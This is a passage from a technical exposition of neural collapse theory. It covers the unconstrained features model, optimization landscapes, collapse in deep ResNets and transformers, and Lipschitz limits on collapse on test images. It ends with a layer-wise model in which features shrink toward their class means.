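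- The weight vector of class k is w_k = √(λ_H/λ_W) h_k.

If c is greater than 1, the penalties outweigh any gain from fitting the labels, so the optimal weights and features are all zero.

Tirer and Bruna's proof bounds the objective from below by a chain of inequalities. A short version needs only two. By the averaging argument, each class has a single feature h_k at the optimum. Let s_k = ⟨w_k, h_k⟩ be its score for the correct class. Apart from the common factor 1/(2C), class k contributes

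‖Wh_k − e_k‖² + λ_W‖w_k‖² + λ_H‖h_k‖².

The squared error is at least (1 − s_k)², with equality when all the wrong scores are zero. The two penalties total at least 2c·s_k, because the squared length of √λ_W w_k − √λ_H h_k cannot be negative, with equality only if that vector is zero. The contribution is therefore at least (1 − s_k)² + 2c·s_k, which is smallest at s_k = 1 − c. All classes can reach this bound at once only if every w_k is parallel to its own h_k and every wrong score is zero. The features of different classes are then orthogonal, and the value of s_k fixes their length.

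For example, take λ_W = 0.04 and λ_H = 0.01. Then c = √0.0004 = 0.02 and √(λ_W/λ_H) = 2, so each feature has squared length 0.98 × 2 = 1.96, or length 1.4. The weight vectors are half as long, 0.7. The score for the correct class is 1.4 × 0.7 = 0.98, and all other scores are zero. The correct class's score stays below its target of 1 because closing the last 0.02 would increase the penalties more than it would reduce the error. If λ_W and λ_H were both ten times as large, that score would drop to 0.8, but the spread within classes would still be exactly zero.

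Tirer and Bruna checked the theorem numerically with four classes, 50 examples per class and 20 feature dimensions. Plain gradient descent from a random start brought the collapse metrics to zero.

### Why orthogonal features form a simplex frame

These features are at right angles, while the class means in a simplex frame are more than 90 degrees apart. The two arrangements differ only in the point from which we measure the angles. For example, three equal edges that meet at the corner of a box are perpendicular. Their far ends form an equilateral triangle, and measured from the center of that triangle, the ends are 120 degrees apart.

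In general, let h_1, …, h_C be orthogonal with squared length ρ, and let μ_G be their mean. The inner product of any h_k with μ_G is ρ/C, and so is the squared length of μ_G. Subtracting the mean therefore lowers every inner product by the same amount:

⟨h_j − μ_G, h_k − μ_G⟩ = ⟨h_j, h_k⟩ − ρ/C.

The centered features have squared length ρ(C−1)/C, and the inner product between features of different classes is −ρ/C. Dividing the inner product by the squared length gives a cosine of −1/(C−1), the value specified by NC2. In the numerical example with ten classes, the squared length is 1.764 and the inner product is −0.196, so the cosine is −1/9.

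If the last layer also has an unpenalized bias b, the subtraction is unnecessary. Tirer and Bruna show that the optimal b is then 1/C for every class, and that the features themselves sum to zero and form a simplex frame. With ten classes and the same penalties, the score is 0.982 for the correct class and 0.002 for each of the others.

### Whether gradient descent can find the optimum

Once W and the features can both change, the objective is no longer convex, because they multiply each other. The smallest case has one weight w, one feature h and a target of 1:

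½(wh − 1)² + (λ/2)(w² + h²).

At w = h = 0 the gradient is zero, so gradient descent started there would stay there. But this point is not a minimum if λ is less than 1. Along the line w = h = t, the objective is ½ − (1−λ)t² + ½t⁴, which falls as t moves away from zero. Along w = −h, it rises. The origin is then a strict saddle, which is a critical point (a point with zero gradient) that has a direction of downward curvature. Gradient descent from a random start almost never ends at a strict saddle.

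Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, studied the cross-entropy version of the model with penalties on W, the features and b. They proved that if the classes are balanced and there are more feature dimensions than classes, every critical point is either a strict saddle or a global minimum, and every global minimum has zero spread and a simplex frame. The proof requires the extra feature dimensions because, to show that the loss curves downward at a saddle, it uses a feature direction that W maps to zero. *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (2022) is a companion analysis for squared error.

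The result suggests that any reasonable optimizer should find collapse. Zhu and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with SGD, with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, and with L-BFGS, which also estimates curvature. The collapse metrics fell toward zero with all three, though the networks differed noticeably in test accuracy. (Zhao and colleagues' later experiments give the optimizer a larger role.)

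People normally penalize a network's weights rather than its features. Zhu and colleagues argue that this makes little difference, because when inputs are bounded, the size of the weights limits the size of the features, so weight decay keeps both small. When they replaced ordinary weight decay with penalties on the last layer and the features, their ResNet collapsed to a similar degree, and its test accuracy fell only from 99.60% to 99.57% on MNIST and from 78.42% to 77.92% on CIFAR-10. This is reasonable support for the substitution, but two small datasets are not enough to show that the penalties are equivalent.

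If the best last layer is a simplex frame, it does not need to be trained, so they also tested networks with W fixed as a simplex frame from the start. These networks reached the same accuracy and within-class collapse as fully trained ones. Reducing the number of features to the number of classes also left accuracy about the same and cut the ResNet's parameters by about 20%.

### Collapse without weight decay

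With cross-entropy, gradient descent can lead to collapse even without a penalty, but for a different reason. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* analyzes gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on free features with no weight decay. No finite W and features minimize cross-entropy in this setting, so both grow forever and only their directions can converge.

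The theorem applies once the total loss over the training set is below log 2, which is possible only if the model classifies every example correctly. The direction then tends toward solutions of the first-order optimality conditions for a new problem: make ½‖W‖² + ½‖H‖² as small as possible, where H is the matrix of all features, while each correct score beats every other score by at least 1. This is the max-margin problem from the 2020 proof, except that the features are now free as well. The smallest margin in the training set can never exceed

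(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²) / (2(C−1)√n),

and only collapsed solutions with ‖W‖ = ‖H‖ reach this limit.

However, the first-order conditions have other solutions. The paper gives an example with four classes and one training example in each. The weight vectors are (1, −1, 0, 0), (−1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, −1) and (0, 0, −1, 1), and each feature equals the weight vector of its class. For each example, the correct class scores 2 and the next-highest class scores 0, a margin of 2. The gradient is parallel to the vectors, so gradient flow makes them longer without turning them. A simplex frame of the same total size would have a margin of 8/3, and a loss of 0.19 per example instead of 0.25.

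The paper proves that such arrangements are unstable, because any solution other than the best collapsed one can be changed slightly to lower the loss while keeping the total size the same. From general results that gradient methods tend to avoid saddles, it infers that gradient flow ends up in collapsed directions, but it does not prove this separately for the growing weights. In the paper's experiments, an 18-layer ResNet trained without weight decay moved toward collapse on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

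Cross-entropy produces collapse without a penalty, but squared error does not always do so. This is probably because training under squared error stops once the scores match their targets, and any spread that does not affect the scores can remain. Under cross-entropy, the class means keep growing, so leftover spread of a fixed size becomes negligible by comparison.

### The central path

Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022), in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, studied how features move toward collapse under mean squared error (MSE). When the features are fixed, a formula gives the best last layer. They used it to split the loss into the loss that would remain with that layer and the extra loss caused by the actual last layer differing from it.

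They measured both parts in VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10. The extra part became negligible early in training. They therefore introduced an idealized central path, along which the last layer is always optimal for the current features. W is then a function of the features, so only the features need an equation of motion.

The loss that remains with the best last layer splits again into two terms, one for the arrangement of the class means and one for the spread within classes. The term for the means fell fastest, and the spread accounted for most of the remaining loss. In these networks, the class means apparently reached their arrangement early, and the rest of training compressed the classes.

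To solve the equations, Han and colleagues assumed no weight decay and a global mean of zero. They also continually rescaled the features to keep the within-class covariance equal to the identity matrix. They justify this by noting that the best last layer makes the same predictions after any invertible linear map of the features. The within-class spread cannot shrink in these coordinates, so collapse appears as the class means growing relative to that spread. Kothapalli describes this as the signal dominating the noise, with a simplex frame as the limit. The rescaling requires the within-class covariance of the unscaled features, Σ_W, to be invertible throughout, which excludes exact collapse at any finite time. Han and colleagues report that Σ_W never reached zero in their experiments either.

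Tirer and colleagues found an error in the step from this result to the NC1 metric. Write S for the square root of Σ_W and B for the matrix that describes the class means. The proof takes the nonzero eigenvalues of S⁻¹BS⁻¹ to be the reciprocals of those of SB†S. That would be true if B had an ordinary inverse, but the class means span only a few of the feature dimensions. Their counterexample is

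S = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], B = [[1, 0], [0, 0]].

The nonzero eigenvalue is 5/9 for the first product and 5 for the second, not 9/5, the reciprocal of 5/9. The claim holds for the rescaled features, since S is then the identity, but in general it fails for the original features, which experiments measure.

Tirer and colleagues also proved a result that avoids both the error and most of the assumptions. They kept the central path but dropped the rescaling and the zero global mean, and required a positive penalty on W. They showed that the trace ratio, which is easier to analyze than the NC1 metric, decreases strictly along the path until it reaches zero. With a penalty on the features, Tr(Σ_W) also falls at least as fast as exp(−2λ_H t), where t is the time in the flow. At λ_H = 0.01, the within-class variance therefore halves at least every 35 units of time.

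### Deep ResNets and transformers

A real network has to compute its features from its inputs, and weight decay applies to the weights that do so. The features with the smallest squared length don't necessarily need the smallest weights. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) proved in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* that this difference disappears in very deep networks of two common types, ResNets and transformers. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words).

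Their theorem covers both cross-entropy and squared error, under these assumptions:

- The classes are balanced, and the network uses LayerNorm, an operation that shifts and rescales each feature vector to have mean zero and a fixed length.
- In a ResNet, no two training inputs are identical. In a transformer, identical contexts always have the same label, which is realistic for classifying text but not for predicting the next word.
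- The penalty applies to all weights except the biases and the input layer.
- Each block of layers has either one linear layer and a constant penalty, or two linear layers and a penalty that shrinks to zero faster than 1/log L as the number of blocks L grows. In the two-layer case, the penalty on the network's last layer stays constant. (For transformers, the count refers to the part of the block that processes each token separately.)

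All global minima are then approximately collapsed, and they get closer to exact collapse as L grows. With one linear layer per block, their distance from exact collapse is at most of order 1/√L, apart from logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the network's depth would roughly halve the bound.

The proof relies on residual blocks adding a correction to their input, which lets a deep network make a large change in many small steps. Suppose the network must multiply a number by e. With L blocks that each multiply by 1 + 1/L, the result approaches e as L grows. Each block has a weight of 1/L, so the squared weights add up to L × (1/L)² = 1/L, which is 0.1 for ten blocks and 0.001 for a thousand. With enough blocks, the network can move the features anywhere with almost no penalty on the blocks' weights, so only the last layer's penalty still matters. The problem then becomes a version of the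 unconstrained features model in which LayerNorm, rather than a penalty, controls the length of the features.

With two linear layers per block, the correction is a product of two weights, so each weight must be about 1/√L. The sum of their squares then no longer vanishes as L grows, which is why the theorem needs a shrinking penalty. This restriction matters because standard transformers have two linear layers in this part of the block and people usually train them with constant weight decay. Súkeník and colleagues give a dataset on which such networks do not approach exact collapse at the global optimum. How close they come in general is an open question.

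The theorem also describes the best possible weights, which training may not find. The network in the proof moves the training examples one at a time, using a separate group of blocks for each, so it would need far more layers than anyone uses. To see what happens at ordinary depths, Súkeník and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 34 blocks for 5,000 epochs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and IMDB, a collection of film reviews. The collapse metrics improved with depth, and for ResNets they roughly followed a power law. Training on the film reviews was sometimes unstable, and the results include only the runs that converged.

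### The data are missing from the model

The main objection to the unconstrained features model is that it leaves out the training inputs. Tirer and Bruna's solution depends on the penalties and, in their original scaling, on the number of classes and examples, but on nothing about the images. It therefore gives exactly zero spread for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It cannot explain why Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto's networks, which had the same design for each dataset, ended with wider classes on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

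The proof for deep ResNets does not fully answer the objection. Its only assumption about the inputs is that they are distinct, so in the limit of infinite depth every balanced labelling, including a random one, has a collapsed optimum.

Zhu and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one and trained four-layer plain networks and 18-layer ResNets of various widths. The networks that were wide enough memorized all the labels, and their features collapsed. This supports the idea that the features of a large network can vary almost freely. Collapse on the training set is therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything useful, since random labels cannot be predicted from new images. Narrower networks made more training errors and collapsed less, which the model cannot explain either because it does not include network width.

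Tirer and colleagues point out that idealized models do not show how dataset complexity, architecture and training settings affect how close a network comes to collapse. Their own model is among the newer work that takes the data into account, and it does so by tying features to those of an earlier layer. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) also does this, and proves within-class collapse for a three-layer network whose features depend on its inputs.

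In a shallow network, the inputs can prevent exact collapse. *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (2024) studies when a network with one hidden layer can produce the collapsed features that would be optimal if features were free. Its hidden units output zero whenever their input is negative, so no feature can have a negative entry. Features of different classes can then be orthogonal only if no two of them are positive in the same coordinate, so each hidden unit can be active for at most one class. Such a unit must compute the same positive number for every training image of its class, using a linear function of the pixels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and each class in the 2020 experiment had 5,000 training images. This gives 5,000 equations with 784 unknowns, and such a system usually has no solution.

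## Continuity: training images compared with new images

A trained network is a continuous function of its input, so small enough changes to an image produce arbitrarily small changes in its feature. This does not prevent the features of training images from shrinking to one point per class, but it gives some reason to expect that the features of new images will not. The argument is that some cats look a lot like dogs, and a continuous map should give nearly identical images similar features. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* notes that the unconstrained features model defines features only for the training examples, so the model cannot be used to judge this argument.

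### Any finite training set can collapse

Continuity permits exact collapse on every finite training set in which no input appears with two different labels. The proof is elementary. Let r be the smallest distance between any two training inputs, and choose a point μ_i for each input x_i. The function

h(x) = Σ_i μ_i · max(0, 1 − ‖x − x_i‖/r)

is continuous. At x_i it equals μ_i, because every other term in the sum is zero there. Choosing the same point for all the inputs of a class gives exact collapse. This function would be useless on new images, however, since it is zero away from the training inputs.

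Smoothness does not rule out collapse either. In *On the emergence of simplex symmetry in the final and penultimate layers*, E and Wojtowytsch (2020) observe that if the classes lie a positive distance apart, a function that is constant on each class extends to an infinitely differentiable function on the whole input space. However, a particular network may not learn such a function, and they give examples of shallow networks whose scores do not become constant on each class under gradient descent.

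Identical images with different labels are rare in real datasets. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found one such image among the 73,257 training images of SVHN. No function, continuous or not, can map that image to two class means. If its feature is at one of them, the copy labeled with the other class adds only about 3×10⁻⁵ to the trace ratio, assuming the means form a simplex frame. This is far too little to explain the spread in real networks.

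### Classes that touch

If two classes touch, a continuous h cannot collapse exactly on the population. Suppose that a sequence of cat pictures and a sequence of dog pictures both converge to the same image x*. Under exact collapse, h equals μ_cat all along the first sequence and μ_dog all along the second. By continuity, h(x*) would have to equal both μ_cat and μ_dog, which are different.

If the classes' sets of possible inputs are closed, bounded and disjoint, they lie a positive distance apart, and a continuous map can collapse each one exactly to a point. A construction by Yang and colleagues nearly shows how. It assumes that inputs of different classes are always at least 2r apart. Their function has one coordinate per class, which is the distance from the input to the nearest possible input of that class, divided by r. For an input of class y, coordinate y is 0 and all the others are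 at least 2.

If every coordinate is also capped at 2, every input of class y has exactly the same feature, with a 0 in position y and a 2 everywhere else. The C points, one for each class, form a simplex frame when measured from their average.

Each pixel in a stored image takes one of a limited number of values, usually 256, so there are only finitely many possible images of a given size. If each had a single correct label, a continuous function could map every image exactly to its class mean. The practical obstacle is that this function would have to be very steep wherever nearly identical images belong to different classes. Two images that differ by one brightness level in one pixel are only 1/255 apart when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

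### How steep the map must be

The Lipschitz constant L of the feature map is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Take inputs x and x′ from different classes, a distance δ apart, and let D be the distance between their class means μ and μ′. The direct route from μ to μ′ is no longer than the route through h(x) and h(x′), so

D ≤ ‖μ − h(x)‖ + ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ + ‖h(x′) − μ′‖.

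The middle term is at most Lδ, so the distances of the two features from their own class means add up to at least D − Lδ.

For example, if D = 2, L = 10 and δ = 0.1, the two distances add up to at least 1. One of the features must then be at least 0.5 from its class mean, which is half the distance from the mean to the midpoint between the classes. Exact collapse would need L to be at least D/δ = 20. Making all the features longer does not help, because it multiplies D and L by the same factor. This bound uses only the triangle inequality. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) makes the related point that if two training points of different classes are very close, a classifier with no training errors must have a large Lipschitz constant near them.

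A few close pairs hardly affect the average spread. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and a fraction p of each can be matched one-to-one with inputs of the other class at most δ away. If Lδ is less than D, squaring and averaging the bound shows that the trace ratio is at least

p(1 − Lδ/D)².

With the numbers above and p = 1%, this is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. That is below Rupa's cut-off of 0.01, so such a network would still count as collapsed. A limit on steepness can therefore rule out exact collapse while allowing very tight classes.

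### Estimating the steepness of real networks

The weights limit how large the Lipschitz constant L can be. A weight matrix stretches distances by at most its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and common activation functions do not stretch distances. L is therefore at most the product of the layers' spectral norms, as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) sets out. For ten layers with a spectral norm of 1.5 each, this upper bound is about 58. Weight decay tends to keep these norms small, so in principle it limits how steep the map can become.

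For deep networks this ceiling is too high to be useful. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) compares it with the largest stretch factor found at the training images, which is a lower bound on L. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, the ceiling was about 40 orders of magnitude higher. The paper also samples a million points across the whole input region of a toy problem with three classes in a plane. The steepest slope among those points was about 144, much closer to the 136 found at the training points than to the ceiling of 389. These measurements concern the network's scores rather than its features, but the ceiling for features is a similar product, without the last layer.

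Khromov and Singh also found that networks become steeper during training. In fully connected networks trained on a small synthetic dataset, the lower bound rose by a factor of 63 with 256 units per hidden layer and by a factor of 40 with 65,536. In the toy problem, the scores changed fastest near the boundaries between classes, where collapse requires the network to be steepest.

If L can grow without bound, even touching classes can collapse in the limit. For example, the function tanh(tx) is continuous for every t, but as t grows it tends to −1 for every negative x and to 1 for every positive x. At x = 0 it stays 0. Continuity rules out exact collapse of touching classes at any finite time, but not necessarily convergence toward it.

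Yang and colleagues measured how close images with different labels come in practice. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column below is D = 2 divided by the smallest such distance between training images of different classes. By Kirszbraun's theorem, a map with that Lipschitz constant can collapse all the training images exactly. The column overstates the steepness that the training images require, because the Euclidean distance between two images is at least as large as the distance used here.

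| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Sufficient L for D = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 9.4 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 21 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 11 |

Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes. The distances leave out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. Test images came no closer to training images of other classes than training images of different classes came to each other. The full populations may contain much closer pairs, but such pairs are evidently rare. Closeness between classes is therefore unlikely to explain most of the spread that networks show on these datasets, on either training or test images.

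Training a network to be less sensitive to small changes in its images does not seem to prevent collapse either. Su, Zhang and Tsilivis (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, found that small adversarial changes to images destroy the simplex frame in ordinary networks, making features jump from one corner to another. Networks trained to resist such changes also collapsed, and the features of the original and altered images formed aligned simplex frames.

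Smoothness can even promote collapse. *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo, 2024) proves an upper bound on the population's within-class spread, relative to the distances between class means. The bound is proportional to the average squared slope of the feature map, because a map that barely changes across a class keeps its features together. The ideal map for collapse is flat within each class and steep only in the gaps between classes. The bound assumes a Poincaré inequality, which a class made up of separate clumps would violate, because a map could be flat on each clump and still send the clumps to different points. In a 13-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, larger step sizes, smaller batches and stronger weight penalties all lowered both the average slope and the spread.

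### Measuring collapse on test images

Even if a suitable map exists, a network has to find it from a limited number of examples, and training longer on them cannot supply the missing information about all other images. Strong test-collapse, in which the features of new inputs converge to the right points, is therefore generally unattainable.

Weak test-collapse, in which an image's features may land on the wrong class's point, is possible in principle. Hui and colleagues show this by adding layers that replace the features with the network's decision, written as a vector with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 elsewhere. This vector changes abruptly at the decision boundary, so a continuous network can reproduce it exactly only if no inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. Otherwise, the network can only approximate it.

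Hui and colleagues trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10. They used cross-entropy without data augmentation and trained for 80,000 SGD steps, when the training loss was close to zero. They measured the trace ratio on the training images and on the test images, using the test images' own class means for the latter. For weak collapse, they grouped the test features into C clusters and measured each feature's distance from the nearest cluster center rather than from its class mean.

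With an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the spread on the training images appeared to approach zero, while both measures of test spread leveled off well above zero. Test spread remained substantial for every combination of dataset and architecture. In some cases, such as VGG on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the training spread did not become negligible either.

The strong measure partly reflects test error. The 2020 ResNet mislabelled about 10.6% of CIFAR-10's test images. Even if every test feature lay exactly at a corner of a simplex frame, with the errors divided evenly among the nine wrong corners, the trace ratio on the test images would be about 0.28. The weak measure does not count a feature at the wrong corner as spread, and it was lower than the strong measure in the CIFAR-10 experiment. But the weak measure did not approach zero, so mislabelled images cannot account for all of the test spread.

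Hui and colleagues also varied the number of training images, from 12,500 to 50,000 on CIFAR-10. With more images, the test spread fell but the training spread rose, and they saw the same pattern with a VGG network on FashionMNIST. This supports the earlier guess that Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto's CIFAR-100 classes were so tight because each had few training images. But the training spread may only be shrinking more slowly with more images. Training stopped once the loss reached 10⁻⁶, and Hui and colleagues expect the training spread to reach zero at every size if training continues forever.

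The gap between training and test spread is not always large. On the four tasks in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, the NC1 metric on held-out data was within a factor of ten of its training value, but those networks had not collapsed even on their training data.

### Collapsed features on a new task

If features did collapse on new images, they would work poorly for any task that needs finer distinctions. Hui and colleagues give the example of ten kinds of image grouped into two classes of five, such as animals and objects. A fully collapsed network would send every image to one of two points. A classifier using only these features could not tell apart the five kinds within a class, so its accuracy on the original ten kinds could not exceed 20%.

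They trained a network with three hidden layers to separate odd digits from even ones in MNIST, and an 18-layer ResNet to separate four kinds of vehicle from four kinds of animal in CIFAR-10. They saved each network at several stages, then retrained each saved copy on different images to recognize the original classes, ten for MNIST and eight for CIFAR-10. Copies with tighter classes on the first task were less accurate on the second.

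This is evidence that collapse can accompany less reusable features, but it does not show that collapse is the cause. The saved copies also differed in how long they had trained on the first task, and training time affects more than the spread. The 20% limit does not apply to these experiments, because retraining adjusted all the layers and could separate the merged kinds again.

### When collapse carries over to new images

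Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They measure the spread for a pair of classes as the average of the two classes' variances, divided by the squared distance between their means. For two equally common classes, this is a quarter of the trace ratio. Writing V_train and V_pop for its values on the training set and the population, they prove that, with high probability,

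V_pop ≤ (V_train + B)(1 + A)².

The terms A and B depend on how much averages over the training images differ from averages over the population. For networks with bounded weights, these differences typically shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of images per class. Sakamoto and Sato obtain the same rate for their measure of variance. With enough data, small spread on the training set therefore implies small spread on new images.

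The amount of data needed depends on how tight the training classes are. If V_train = 0.001 and A = B = 0.05, the bound on V_pop is 0.056, or 56 times V_train. If classes touch, a growing training set will contain ever closer pairs of images from different classes, and keeping V_train at zero will require an ever steeper map. The weights then cannot stay bounded, so the guarantee no longer applies.

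Galanti and colleagues trained convolutional networks on four image datasets, and the spread fell during training on both training and test images. Much of the apparent disagreement with the results of Hui and colleagues is about definitions. Hui and colleagues fix the training set and let training time go to infinity, while the theorem of Galanti and colleagues becomes informative as the number of images grows.

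Kothapalli compared the two sets of results and found a similar pattern. On Mini-ImageNet, a smaller dataset drawn from ImageNet, Galanti and colleagues measured a test spread roughly ten times the training spread. Kothapalli also noted that the test spread on CIFAR-10 was about as small as the training spread of the 152-layer ImageNet network from 2020. That comparison is rough because one figure is a trace ratio and the other is an NC1 metric.

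If the training set has collapsed exactly and a new image lies within ε of a training image of its own class, then by the definition of L, the new image's feature is at most Lε from the class mean. With L = 10 and ε = 0.01, that distance is at most 0.1. But a new photograph is rarely within such a small ε of one in the training set, pixel by pixel.

Diyuan Wu and Marco Mondelli take a different approach in *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, proving that collapse on the training set and good performance on new data can occur together. Their network has three layers. The first is infinitely wide, and the features it helps produce pass through a linear last layer. They first show that whenever the squared-error loss and its gradient are both small, the features are close to

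W(WᵀW)⁻¹Y,

apart from a constant factor, where W is here the transpose of the usual last-layer matrix and Y contains the label vectors. Two examples with the same label have the same column in this matrix, so any spread within a class must come from the remaining error. Long enough training makes that error small.

For their result on new data, Wu and Mondelli assume that the classes are well separated. Each class k must have a vector u_k, of length at most M, such that u_k·x is at least τ for every possible input x of class k and below −τ for every input of any other class. Inputs of different classes are then more than 2τ/M apart, so classes cannot touch. Training first optimizes the earlier layers with the last layer fixed, then trains all the layers together. Wu and Mondelli prove that the training features then come as close to collapse as desired, except during occasional periods of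 limited total length, and that the test error tends to zero as the number of training examples n grows.

The separation condition is hard to meet because a single flat boundary in pixel space must divide each class from all the others. Photographs of cats and dogs probably do not meet it. The guarantee also requires a lot of data. One of the two terms in the bound on the test error is 6C√(log(2/q)/n), where q is the allowed probability that the bound fails. For ten classes, 60,000 training examples and q = 0.05, this term alone is 0.47, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 130 million examples. The theorem covers the labels of new inputs, not the spread of their features. A new feature can be far from its class mean and still be on the correct side of every boundary.

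## Layers that can move features only a limited distance

There is a continuous function that collapses the training images, but a network has to build it from a fixed number of layers, and each layer can move the features it receives only a limited distance. Tirer and colleagues designed a model around this limit. Like the unconstrained features model, it optimizes the feature of every training example directly, but it adds a penalty for moving a feature away from where an earlier layer put it.

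### A price for moving features

With C classes of n examples each, the objective is

(1/(2Cn)) ‖WH − Y‖² + (λ_W/(2C)) ‖W‖² + (λ_H/(2Cn)) ‖H‖² + (β/(2Cn)) ‖H − H₀‖².

The columns of H are the final features, and the columns of Y are the target vectors. The first three terms are the squared error and the two penalties from the free-feature model. The matrix H₀ contains the features of the same examples at an earlier layer and stays fixed during the optimization over W and H. The last term adds up the squared distances between the earlier and final features, and β sets how strongly moving the features is penalized.

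Without the common factor 1/(Cn), an example whose scores are all zero contributes ½ to the error. At β = 10, moving its feature a distance of 1 adds 5 to the objective, so the optimizer moves features only slightly. As β grows without limit, H approaches H₀. At β = 0, there is no penalty for moving features, and every optimum is exactly collapsed, as in the earlier theorem.

The role of 1/β becomes clear from the condition for an optimum. Let ℒ(H) be the sum of the first three terms when W is the best last layer for H. Setting the gradient of the whole objective to zero gives

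H − H₀ = −(Cn/β) ∇ℒ(H).

The features therefore move from H₀ in a direction that lowers ℒ, by a distance proportional to 1/β. Several flexible layers can move features farther than one simple layer can, so Tirer and colleagues interpret 1/β as the complexity of the layers between H₀ and H.

This is only an analogy, since no formula gives β from the weights of a real layer. A real layer also applies the same function to every example, while the model penalizes each feature's movement separately. The analogy fits ResNets best, because the correction each block adds can be small once the classes are well separated.

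When β is large, the condition describes a short stretch of gradient flow from H₀, lasting for time t = 1/β. The trace ratio strictly decreases along this flow, by the central-path theorem described earlier. Tirer and colleagues deduce that H has a lower trace ratio than H₀ when β exceeds a threshold that depends on H₀. Earlier models with several free layers could not describe this gradual decrease, because their optimal features have zero spread in every layer.

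### Why some spread always remains

A short calculation shows why the model never reaches exact collapse unless H₀ has already collapsed. At the optimum, a feature h of class k that started at h₀ satisfies

(WᵀW + (λ_H + β)I) h = Wᵀe_k + βh₀.

The term Wᵀe_k is the same for every example of the class, so it disappears when we subtract the class average from both sides. Let d be the deviation of h from its class mean, and d₀ the deviation of h₀ from its own. In a direction in which W stretches vectors by a factor s,

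d = β/(β + λ_H + s²) · d₀.

For any finite β above zero, the fraction lies strictly between 0 and 1, so each deviation shrinks but does not disappear. The trace ratio requires the separate theorem because the class means could also shrink.

The penalties from the earlier example, λ_W = 0.04 and λ_H = 0.01, give weight vectors of length 0.7 at the collapsed optimum, so s² = 0.49. If H₀ is close to that optimum and β = 10, the fraction is 10/10.5, or about 0.95. The theorem of Tirer and colleagues gives the same value to first order in 1/β. It states that the smallest factor by which a deviation shrinks is

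1 − √(λ_H/λ_W)/β = 1 − 0.5/10 = 0.95.

If each further layer shrank the deviations by the same factor, ten layers would reduce them to 61% of their original size and the within-class variance to 38%. The variance would halve about every seven layers.

These figures apply only to the C directions that the last layer uses. In all other directions s is zero, the fraction is 10/10.01, and the variance would take almost 350 layers to halve. The central-path theorem guarantees at least this rate, exp(−2λ_H t), with t = 0.1 for each step. The last layer of a typical network leaves most directions unused, so even in this model most of the feature space compresses very slowly. In Xu and Liu's ImageNet network, the spread outside the span of the class means grew.

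### Why the spread shrinks faster than errors in the arrangement

Class means can also deviate from their ideal positions. To first order, the complete set of factors that Tirer and colleagues derive gives these values for the same example, with c = √(λ_H λ_W) = 0.02:

| Deviation from exact collapse | Factor | Value at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread in directions the last layer uses | 1 − √(λ_H/λ_W)/β | 0.950 |
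| Spread in all other directions | 1 − λ_H/β | 0.999 |
| Wrong lengths of class means, or wrong angles between them | 1 − 4λ_H(1 − c)/β | 0.996 |

One step removes 5% of a deviation within a class but only 0.4% of an error in the lengths or angles of the means. Errors in the means shrink more slowly because W can adapt when a whole class shifts. If every cat feature moves a little to the left, a slightly different weight vector fits them almost as well, so there is little pressure to move them back. But no single weight vector fits all the cat features if half move left and half move right, so the error falls only if the features come together.

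Tirer and colleagues connect this with the common observation that NC1 metrics reach lower values than NC2 metrics in trained networks. However, NC1 metrics use squared distances and the usual NC2 metrics do not. Squaring turns a relative deviation of 0.1 into 0.01, so the NC1 metric could be ten times lower even if both kinds of error were equally large.

The analysis also shows that, near collapse, a deviation in one class has little effect on the others. In the example, a deviation is multiplied by at most 0.002 when it carries over to another class, so the cat features' remaining deviation comes almost entirely from the cat features at the earlier layer. This might not hold with many classes, because small contributions from the other classes can add up.

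The factors also depend on the penalties. A larger λ_H pulls each class's features together more strongly. Tirer and colleagues tested this prediction by changing the weight decay of a ResNet.

### Training one layer at a time

In the model, H₀ stays fixed while H changes. Ordinary training changes all layers together, so Tirer and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to their assumptions. They trained a plain network with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10, froze that layer, inserted a new one after it and trained only the new layer and the last layer. They repeated this until the network had ten hidden layers. Each hidden layer had 3,072 units, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and they trained each for three epochs with Adam and cross-entropy.

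Both the NC1 metric and the trace ratio of the deepest features fell as the number of layers increased. This matches the model's prediction, even though the theorem assumes squared error.

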